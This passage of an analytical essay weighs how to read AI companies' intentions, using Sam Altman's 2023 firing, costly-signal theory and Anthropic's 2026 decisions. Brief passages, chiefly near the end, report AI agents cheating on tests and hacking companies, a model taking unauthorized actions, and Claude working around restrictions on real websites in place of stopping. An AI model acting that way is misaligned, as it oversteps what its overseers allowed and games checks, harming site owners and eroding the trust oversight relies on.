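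AI companies do have internal conflicts. Leike described one when he complained that safety had taken a backseat to products, and OpenAI's board and chief executive were openly at odds in November 2023. Managers can also mistake unrelated criticism for a coordinated campaign when former employees, nonprofit groups, journalists and a rival's lawyers all attack their company in the same month for different reasons.

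Jervis's point applies less well to an AI company, which is much smaller than the Soviet state and whose chief executive can usually stop a product launch or a lobbying effort. Believing that a company has one plan also assumes less than believing in a conspiracy, because companies are supposed to coordinate. An outsider who always attributes a company's actions to confusion will excuse too much. It helps to find out who approved each action and whether they knew about the other actions, which emails in a court case sometimes reveal. A company is responsible for the combined effect of what its departments do, whether or not anyone planned it.

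### When distrust is earned

People who distrust a company may say that they aren't guessing at its motives, because they have watched it break its word and expect it to do so again. This is often a good argument. If a company has broken eight of ten promises about safety testing, that record is a better guide to whether it will keep the next one than any theory about its executives' characters. An outsider may not need to know whether the company broke the earlier promises out of greed, dishonesty or disorganization. The motive matters more for deciding whom to blame, or for predicting what the company would do if its circumstances changed.

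But a person who simply dislikes the company will also claim to be judging it by its record. One difference is that a record can be written down as a list of dated promises that someone could check, including those the company kept. It leaves out events whose meaning depends on what the reader already thought. In the invented year of notes on an AI company, only the auditor's two reports belonged in such a record. OpenAI's record should include the exit agreements, because the documents exist, and its later promise about vested equity, which former employees can check. Sutskever's departure doesn't belong in it unless someone establishes why he left.

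Distrust based on a record should also fall when the record improves. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a record into a forecast. It adds one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken promise to the count. With two promises kept out of ten, the chance that the company keeps the next one is 3 in 12, or 25 percent. If it then keeps five in a row, the chance rises to 8 in 17, or 47 percent. The rule counts all promises equally, so a critic can fairly object that those five were easy to keep and reveal little about the company's sincerity. But the critic should be able to say which harder promise would count, because an estimate that would stay at 25 percent whatever the company did is no longer based on its record.

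The track record of a company or critic is mainly evidence about similar conduct. If a company has misled its employees about their contracts, outsiders have reason to check its other statements, but less reason to conclude that it falsifies safety tests. Likewise, a former employee who made a bad forecast about AI may still accurately report what managers said in a meeting.

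## The removal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the explanations offered

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. The board gave almost no reasons at the time, so people supplied their own, often within hours. Outsiders rarely learn which guesses about a board's decision were right, but in this case they later got a law firm's findings, a former director's account, detailed reporting and sworn testimony. We can use this evidence to check the early explanations and ask whether the mistakes follow from what people already believed.

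### What was public on each day

Two of the board's six members, Altman and Brockman, ran the company. The four who removed Altman were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no details, as Robison noted in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The directors also wrote that OpenAI existed to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) benefits all humanity. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as board chairman and quit within hours.

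At a staff meeting soon afterwards, employees asked Sutskever whether the removal was a coup. He replied that the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that some employees took this to mean Altman had been developing AI too fast. The public now had two official reasons, candor and the mission, but no explanation of how they were connected.

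In a memo to staff that leaked on November 18, an OpenAI executive attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. The executive ruled out malfeasance and the company's handling of money, business, safety, security or privacy as causes. By that evening, Altman was reportedly discussing a return, and *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) had the phrase "boardroom coup" in its headline.

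Those talks failed on November 19, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

On November 20, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned, and the number soon passed 700. The employees complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations and had said that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

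On November 21, The New York Times reported that the directors had been feuding for over a year, partly about who should fill empty seats. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison called this the first reporting to offer "a glimmer of an explanation". Late that day, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to keep his seat.

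On November 22, Reuters reported that before the dismissal, researchers had written to the board about an advance called Q*. Reuters' anonymous sources said Q* could do basic math without outside help. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) explains that some observers took this as a sign of logical reasoning, and therefore a major step toward artificial general intelligence. Other sources soon disputed both the size of the advance and its role in the firing.

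### One firing, several stories

Many people worried about AI catastrophe assumed that the board shared their worry. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, commenters in a thread titled *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* began listing what each director had said about the danger. One hoped that the company would now "install a better direction towards AI safety". The commenters had some evidence for this reading, because a press report posted in the thread described employees arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. They also considered other causes, including undisclosed financial interests and securities fraud.

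In a thread with the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was glad Altman was fired *if* the board had acted because he was taking the company in an unsafe direction. Another called the board's behavior "grossly unprofessional". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its members have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

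Critics of effective altruism held the directors' links to the movement against them. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) argued from the leaked memo that if there was no malfeasance, the complaint about candor looked like a pretext. It attributed the firing instead to the directors' ties to effective altruism, and concluded that a "tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked OpenAI.

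This argument relied on only part of the memo. The executive had also ruled out the company's safety practices as a cause and named a breakdown in communications, which is close to the board's original explanation. A chief executive can also mislead a board without doing anything a company would call malfeasance. The claim that every director had links to the movement was weakest for D'Angelo. LessWrong commenters had found a September post in which he praised an article about the unintended consequences of pausing AI research. He had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but so had Altman.

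Writers who disliked both camps also described a conflict of beliefs. Before Altman's return, The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* called the dismissal "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism". An academic's article of November 22, republished by the University of Edinburgh as *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, treated the split as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and heavy water use. The AI researcher Gary Marcus worried instead about the investors' campaign, which made him feel sick, according to Mollman's (2023) November 19 report, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*. One can object to investors overpowering a nonprofit board without knowing why the board acted.

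Business commentators looked first at money and deals. Robison quoted the newsletter writer Eric Newcomer, who wrote that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was really burning. Robison also quoted the journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources described a split between profit and nonprofit factions. A reporter at Semafor noted that Altman had been raising a separate investment fund, but said any connection to his removal was unclear.

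TechCrunch listed eight theories on the day of the firing and checked several against public information. A serious security failure seemed unlikely because the board had just promoted Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to interim chief executive, and such a failure would have reflected on her too. TechCrunch also used her promotion as evidence against the theory that Altman had played down the legal risk of training on copyrighted books. From the announcement, the writer inferred that the cause was professional, not legal or personal. TechCrunch also predicted that the truth would take a long time to emerge because the participants had probably signed confidentiality agreements, which was a good guess given the exit agreements that Piper uncovered six months later.

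Some people suspected a hidden breakthrough before Reuters, citing its sources, first published the name Q*. On November 16, the day before he was fired, Altman said that in the past few weeks he had been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". After the firing, people reread this as a clue. One LessWrong commenter thought the dismissal made sense only if OpenAI was "at the precipice of AGI".

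By November 21, a person familiar with the board's thinking had defended its decision in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*. The source said that the directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being candid, and that they thought they couldn't oversee the development of powerful AI if they couldn't trust what he told them. According to the source, no single incident or massive recent leap in AI capability had prompted the decision. Axios pointed out that the leaked memo and the original announcement both fitted this account, whereas The Daily Beast had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same memo.

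### The probabilities people recorded

Few commentators put probabilities on their explanations of the firing. One forum commenter who did had warned beforehand that effective altruists were gaining power in ways that would alarm outsiders. In the first days after the firing, this commenter gave a 20 to 25 percent probability that effective altruists on the board had tried to seize control, perhaps to arrange a merger with Anthropic, and that the accusations that Altman had lied would turn out to be unfounded.

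Someone replied with three alternatives. The directors might never have given Altman a fair chance, might have caught him in one blatant deception, or might have gradually lost trust in him. This person favored gradual loss of trust, but gave this whole view no more than a 50 percent chance of being right. They added that the board's wording might be literally accurate, yet misleading to readers who expect such announcements to be tactful understatements.

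People bet real money on what would happen next on Polymarket, a site where the price of a contract in cents is roughly the probability in percent. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that on November 20 traders put the chance that Altman would be chief executive again by the end of the year at 10 percent, and the chance that prosecutors would charge him with a crime by November 30 at 1 percent. On November 21, Reynolds (2023) reported that traders gave Shear a 68 percent chance of still being chief executive at the end of the week. Altman agreed to return that day. His return doesn't prove that the 10 percent estimate was wrong, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen about one time in ten.

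A prediction market on why something happened needs someone to decide what the cause was. On Manifold, people bet 1.7 million units of play money on why the board had fired Altman. *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), a blog post about forecasting, describes how the market's rules caused problems. Anyone could add an answer, so traders split their bets between near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". The market's creator had promised to resolve every true answer as true, which rewarded vague answers. When someone proposed the board's own explanation, that Altman had not been consistently candid, the creator disqualified it for explaining nothing.

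By December 4, the leading answers mostly described one story, that the board thought Altman was manipulating it to get rid of Toner. A second Manifold market had mutually exclusive answers and apparently let its creator divide the credit, for example 90 percent to one cause and 10 percent to another. Traders there also favored the attempt to oust a director over explanations such as a secret breakthrough. On a separate question, they thought Q* existed but played no part in the firing. The markets had not yet resolved, but these prices came within three weeks of the event and have held up well.

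Another market shows how hard it can be to write a rule about a motive. It concerned whether information would emerge by mid-2024 that the board had removed Altman over "personal, non-AI issues". *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reproduces the rules. Only the board's reasoning counted, even if the board was mistaken. Using influence to get someone fired would count as personal, but keeping secrets to manipulate the board into a decision would not. The answer was no if no qualifying information appeared.

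Those rules conflict in the situation reporters later described, in which Altman allegedly misled one director to remove another. In March 2024, while traders were arguing over the rules, a participant consulted Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3 Opus, which put the chance of a "no" at about 80 percent. The chatbot could read the rules but had no more information about the board's motives than the traders did.

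A smaller market, Manifold's *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?*, concerns an account in which the directors made a sound tactical move and achieved their aims. The market had 18 traders and a price of 26 percent. It doesn't close until 2028 and resolves on whether the "general impression" is correct, so traders are partly predicting what its creator will think.

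### What the record added

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the removal for a committee of OpenAI's new board, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the November 17 announcement had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". They attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company.

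The summary is the strongest single piece of evidence about the board's reasons, but OpenAI did not publish the full report, and its new leadership had an obvious interest in telling customers that nobody had been worried about product safety. The lawyers' statement that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" has also caused confusion. It means that the directors were free to keep him, not that they were wrong to dismiss him, because the lawyers found that the board had acted within its broad discretion.

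Toner explained the firing in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information and misrepresented events, and had sometimes lied outright. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted one of her examples, that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

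In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published a more detailed account, in an article and in a book. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarized the main allegations:

- Altman told the board that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.
- He told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a safety review. The head lawyer denied having said so.
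- He told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over an article Toner had written. McCauley had said no such thing.

Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, also drawing on the book, adds that Murati gave the board a screenshot of the message about the safety review. She also described a toxic management style, in which Altman brought a human resources representative to their private meetings until she promised not to share certain information with the board.

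According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, the directors kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They didn't even tell Murati why they had dismissed Altman, and she soon joined the campaign to bring him back. Many had taken the board's silence as a sign that it had nothing to report, but the silence was poor evidence of that, as was the silence of OpenAI's former employees.

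The sworn evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever before the trial, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces his testimony. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the board a memo in 2023 in which he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and wrote that Altman set executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Her account matches what Axios's source had said two and a half years earlier.

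Sutskever's testimony leaves safety as a possible part of the explanation. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he testified that he had spent a year gathering material for a 52-page document, and that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* described his testimony as complicating matters for both sides. Sutskever had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return. But the regret he expressed publicly in 2023 was about the damage to OpenAI, and he could regret that without withdrawing what he had written about Altman.

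On May 18, 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI found unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict left the allegations about Altman's conduct largely unresolved, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted, and the jury's role was only advisory (Fortune, 2026). Musk had argued that he was responding to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed in 2023, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), while OpenAI replied that he had sued because he couldn't control the company.

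This evidence comes from fewer independent witnesses than it seems to. Murati's screenshots supported much of Sutskever's document. That document informed the board's decision, which Toner then described in public. Hagey's reporting appears to draw on the same material. Someone who counts the memo, the interview, the book and the testimony as four independent confirmations is counting some of Murati's complaints several times. The repetition matters less for establishing what the board believed, because the directors are the best witnesses to that.

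### The explanations against the record

The table scores each explanation as an account of why the board acted. Whether the board was right to act is a separate question.

| Explanation | Who offered it early | Verdict from the later record |
|---|---|---|
| The directors no longer trusted Altman to be candid | The board; Axios's source | **Supported** as their reason. No court has ruled on the conduct they alleged |
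| Altman and other directors were fighting over control of the board | The New York Times; Manifold traders | **Supported** as part of the loss of trust |
| The board objected to unsafe or hasty development | Safety advocates; The Nation | **Contradicted** as the direct cause. Safety was one reason why candor mattered |
| Effective altruists used candor as a pretext | The Daily Beast | **Contradicted** on the pretext. Each director's private motives are still unknown |
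| The firing was a step toward a merger with Anthropic | A forum commenter, at 20 to 25 percent | Merger talks **supported**. Any plan made before the firing is **unknown** |
| OpenAI was hiding financial trouble | Readers of Newcomer; TechCrunch as one theory | **Contradicted** for company finances. Altman's undisclosed role in a fund was a complaint |
| OpenAI had made a frightening breakthrough | Reuters' sources; some LessWrong commenters | **Contradicted** as the cause. How much Q* mattered as research is a separate question |
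| Altman had committed some personal misconduct | TechCrunch as one theory | **Contradicted** by the stated reasons; no evidence that it played a part |

The merger theory is the hardest to assess. Reynolds relayed a report on November 21 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected a merger offer from OpenAI's board that would have included replacing Altman. *Mantic Monday* later discussed what was evidently the same rumor and noted that traders thought the board had never tried to merge. The traders seem to have been wrong and the rumor largely right, since merger talks did take place and Sutskever discussed them in the deposition, as Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. But the talks don't show that the directors fired Altman in order to merge, because a board that has just lost its chief executive and is about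 to lose its staff has reasons to seek a merger that it didn't have a week earlier. The forum commenter's full account also required the accusations of lying to be unfounded, which the sworn testimony makes much harder to believe.

People who took the board's wording at face value interpreted the firing most accurately. They included Axios's source, the forum user who favored a gradual loss of trust as the explanation, and to some extent TechCrunch's writer, who called "not consistently candid" a diplomatic way of saying that Altman had lied. Axios's source turned out to be right, but readers at the time had little reason to change their minds based on that account. The source was close to the board, and if the board had invented a pretext, its friends would probably have repeated it to reporters.

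Many others rejected the literal reading because it seemed too minor. As Axios observed, companies usually announce an executive's departure with faint praise or a euphemism, so observers assumed that such blunt language must point to something enormous. That inference would have been sensible for an ordinary corporate board with a communications department. But these four directors had moved fast because they expected Altman to fight back, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, and had barely prepared to explain themselves. Much of what observers took for concealment of a larger plan was haste, and their mistake was the kind Jervis described, in which outsiders see more planning than there is.

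### Which mistakes a prior on danger can explain

A high prior on danger would make two of the mistaken explanations more attractive. People who expect AI companies to take reckless risks would readily believe that a board had acted to stop one. People who expect a sudden and dangerous advance would find the Q* explanation more plausible than people who think of AI as ordinary software. A low prior on danger could lead to The Daily Beast's mistake, because someone who thinks fear of AI is baseless will tend to see directors who share that fear as ideologues.

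But many safety advocates and their harshest critics agreed that the board had fired Altman out of fear of AI, and disagreed about whether it should have. Writers who thought both camps were deluded gave the same explanation. Prior views on AI risk seem to have affected whether people approved of the firing much more than how they explained it.

A simpler reason for the shared mistake is that observers had read the same news. The announcement mentioned the mission, Sutskever repeated it to staff, and the first detailed reports described a conflict between caution and speed. As this account spread, *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) combined The Atlantic's description of a struggle between "two ideological extremes" with a New York Times report that Sutskever was alarmed about the technology. At the end of November, Columbia Journalism Review was still quoting the technology analyst Benedict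 Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI". An observer with no strong view on AI risk could reasonably have believed this too.

Other mistaken explanations had little to do with views on AI risk. People suspected problems with OpenAI's finances, a data leak or copyright because of what they knew about technology companies. The merger theory came from distrust of a particular group, so a low prior on the directors' sincerity explains it better than any view of AI does. Its best-known advocate on the forum was criticizing people in effective altruism circles.

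Some people also reached conclusions one would not expect from their prior views on AI risk. The blogger thezvi takes the risk of extinction from AI very seriously, yet argued from early on that Altman was fired over his honesty, not over safety. This is an imperfect counterexample because many investors were saying that the episode had discredited everyone who worried about AI, which gave safety advocates a motive to deny that safety concerns had caused the firing. OpenAI's new board had its own motive to deny this. Since the two groups disagree about nearly everything else in the affair, their agreement is stronger evidence than either group's claim alone.

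One case can't show that prior views on AI risk generally shape how people explain such events. Nobody recorded the commentators' views before November 17, so we have to infer them from what they wrote, often in the same articles we are trying to explain. The quoted statements are also a small selection from thousands, and it's easy to pick a safety advocate who attributed the removal to safety concerns and overlook one who suspected fraud.

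Even a clean example would be weak evidence that priors shaped interpretations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety advocates had a 90 percent chance of blaming a safety dispute if they were relying on their priors, and a 75 percent chance if they were only following the news. Seeing them blame a safety dispute would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, enough to raise confidence that they relied on their priors from 50 percent to about 55 percent. Reaching 86 percent would take ten independent cases of this strength, and cases in which the same commentators interpret the same few companies are not independent.

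## What a company's statements and sacrifices reveal about its intentions

The most accurate interpretations of Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 came from people who took the OpenAI board's explanation literally. Believing whatever companies say is still a poor general rule, because a company can usually say the same things whether or not it means them.

Cheap talk is a statement that an insincere speaker can make as easily as a sincere one. Suppose 90 percent of sincere AI companies would publish a statement about how seriously they take safety, and 80 percent of insincere ones would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1. An observer who gave a company a 50 percent chance of being sincere should raise that to 53 percent after reading its statement.

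A costly signal is an action that would be a greater sacrifice for an insincere actor than for a sincere one. Suppose that half of sincere companies would delay a profitable product for safety reasons, but only one in ten insincere companies would. The likelihood ratio is 5, so an observer who thought a company had a 50 percent chance of being sincere should raise that estimate to 83 percent after a delay. An observer who began at 10 percent should move to 36 percent after the delay, but only to 11 percent after a safety statement that both kinds of company are almost equally likely to make.

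With these invented numbers, it would take about 14 independent statements to provide as much evidence as one sacrifice. Statements are rarely independent, since a company that has published one safety statement will readily publish another. Publishing no statement would be stronger evidence than publishing one. It should lower the estimated probability that a company is sincere from 50 to 33 percent, which gives insincere companies a good reason to publish a statement.

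The size of a sacrifice matters less than whether an insincere company would also have made it. A company might give $10 million to safety research out of conviction or for the good press. The gift distinguishes these motives only if the press coverage is worth less than $10 million, because a company with no interest in the research would then have kept the money.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists developed these ideas to explain how governments convince each other that a threat or promise is real. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied them to AI. The brief later came up in allegations that Altman tried to remove Toner from OpenAI's board.

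The four kinds of costly signal in the brief come from the political scientist Kai Quek, who sorted signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argued that earlier researchers had noticed only two of the four, tied hands and sunk costs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An AI example from the brief |
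|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does next | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Tools that keep account of how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by its later actions | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

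A company that spends heavily on interpretable models gets more value from that investment if it later insists on understanding its systems before selling them. If it meant to sell them regardless, it would have wasted much of the money.

The brief also discussed two real decisions, OpenAI's to publish a system card with GPT-4 and Anthropic's to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. According to the brief, Anthropic's delay was an installment cost, because the company gave up possible future revenue, and it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

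A public promise ties a company's hands only if somebody notices when the company breaks it and penalizes the company. CDT (2025), a US nonprofit that works on technology policy, cited a report that Google had violated its 2023 commitment to publish reports on all significant new models it released. CDT also noted that the incentive to break such promises may grow. A more capable model may earn more, so a company loses more revenue if keeping a promise delays the release. If a company kept a promise when its models earned little, that is therefore weak evidence that it will keep the same promise now.

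People may also misjudge costly signals. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country threatens another with war over territory. The participants read that the threat had cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost at all, while a large one made it much more believable. The exception was reducible costs, which made the threat more believable even when they were small. In an earlier experiment described in Quek's paper, senders with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was informative, but receivers were equally likely to give in with or without it. Neither experiment involved companies, but people who follow AI may similarly ignore small sacrifices that deserve some weight.

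### Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

Jim Naureckas (2026), of the media criticism group FAIR, asked why the people who make AI say it might destroy humanity but keep making it. He found a plausible answer in an article by Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who wrote that "wildly overwrought claims" had driven the industry from the beginning, and that many of these claims were about how destructive its products could be.

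The argument that such warnings are marketing is strong. A model that could shut down a power grid must be very capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. The company can issue the warning without having to stop selling anything, and outsiders can't easily check the claim while the model stays private. If the government responds with rules, a large company can afford to follow them, but a start-up may not be able to. Small (2026) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking this advantage, which economists call regulatory capture.

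In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus describes a pattern of "scare, hype, release". In 2019, OpenAI called a model too dangerous to release. Some of the people who signed that announcement later founded Anthropic, which said the same about another model in 2026. Both companies eventually released their models. Marcus also points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after its warning.

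One reply is that warnings invite regulation, which can be expensive. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a case for regulating frontier AI. In the same period, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all". This reply is weaker if a company can call for regulation in public while working against it elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI liked some of OpenAI's policy proposals in April, but pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

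Warnings can also alarm customers, which is why airlines don't advertise that their planes might crash. A warning that a future system will be too intelligent to control at least makes the company building it look capable, but a report that its current model ignores instructions does not. If warnings were only marketing, companies would issue plenty of the first kind and avoid the second. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which it had to balance against unauthorized behavior. Buyers may want a more persistent model, but they are unlikely to want one that takes unauthorized actions.

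A warning can also be both sincere and profitable. People who sell smoke alarms benefit from the fear of fire, and most of them presumably think the danger is real. If a sincere and an insincere company would both issue a profitable warning, the warning has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it isn't evidence of either sincerity or insincerity. Critics who have shown that a company profits from its warnings often write as if the warnings were evidence of insincerity.

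Another possible answer to Naureckas's question is that a company sincerely fears the technology but builds it because it expects its competitors to continue, though an insincere company could use the same explanation as a convenient excuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that AI development might need to slow down, and that no company could risk slowing down alone.

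Some critics avoid the marketing charge. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* does so because "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you". It argues instead that Anthropic dropped a binding commitment as its valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion. This kind of criticism is better because readers can check what the commitment was and when the company dropped it.

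### Five decisions, each with two explanations

An observer can learn about sincerity from a decision only by asking what each kind of company would have done in the same position. The table gives plausible answers for five decisions.

| Decision | A sincere company would | An insincere company would |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages (2019) | Hold back the full model, watch for misuse and release it if little appears | Hold it back for the headlines and release it once they fade |
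| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Give defenders a head start and sell the model widely when safeguards are ready | Let well-known partners in first and sell the model widely when demand has built up |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (2026) | Keep refusing as the penalties grow | Refuse while the publicity is good, then settle |
| Anthropic reports its models' actions on real websites (October 2026) | Report what it finds, even if nobody else would have noticed | Report only what is likely to come out anyway |
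| OpenAI's leaders propose limits on AI (November 2026) | Name a limit that would restrict OpenAI, and someone to check it | Support limits in general and resist specific ones |

In February 2019, OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 but at first released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The two explanations predict nearly the same sequence of events. Waiting cost OpenAI little revenue because it wasn't selling GPT-2, and attention was useful because it was raising money that year. The episode is therefore poor evidence in either direction, and Marcus's argument loses some force if its first example fits a sincere company equally well.

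Anthropic had more to lose in 2026. On April 7 it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release publicly. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. It instead gave access to about 40 selected technology partners, including Amazon, Google and Apple, so that they could strengthen their defenses before others had similar models. Small reported that Mythos had found thousands of major security vulnerabilities.

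Commentators on opposite sides interpreted the decision in line with their existing views. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, warned that the model could enable biological and chemical weapons. Marcus thought that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, noted that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and called this solid incremental progress. One can also read the same scores as a halving of the failure rate, from 33 to 17 percent. The capability was real, whatever Anthropic's reasons for announcing it as it did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the institute uses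 for testing.

About two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and put Mythos on general sale. Marcus took this as proof that the company had only pretended the model was dangerous, but a company that sincerely wanted to give defenders a head start would also have released the model eventually. Outsiders can't calculate what the delay cost Anthropic, because they would have to subtract what the partners paid and what the publicity was worth from two months of lost wider sales. It would be more informative if a company stated at the start what must happen before it releases a model, such as its partners fixing a certain share of the vulnerabilities, because outsiders could later check whether it waited.

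The journalist Mathew Ingram compared such companies to the boy who cried wolf, if the boy were also selling shares in "Wolf Inc." But he also pointed out in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that the wolf does come in the fable. The villagers lost their sheep even though they had judged the boy's honesty correctly.

### Refusing a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of sincerity among the five cases. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In March, Drew (2026) reported in *AI Agenda* that the Defense Department had then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut off commercial ties, and that the company said it would sue. A federal appeals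 court upheld the designation two to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Many insincere companies would have accepted the government's terms, perhaps with a vague clause to show their staff. A desire for publicity could explain an early refusal, because some customers and researchers admire a company that stands up to the military. That motive is a less convincing explanation for a dispute that was still in court months later.

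An action shows how much a company was willing to sacrifice only if the company foresaw the loss, and CSET's brief warns that signals can be costly by accident. If Anthropic expected a short quarrel, its first refusal showed little. Its later conduct shows more. After the designation, it could presumably have offered to drop its terms, but in October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

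The refusal is also much stronger evidence about the two uses Anthropic refused than about whether the company would stop training a dangerous model if its competitors continued. A reader could reasonably believe that Anthropic is sincere about surveillance and still share Tech Trenches' doubts about its other commitments.

People who agree that Anthropic meant what it said may still disagree about whether that is reassuring, because firm principles make a supplier less reliable for a customer that wants no restrictions. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the majority of the appeals court accepted this argument.

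### Reporting one's own failures

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* said that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

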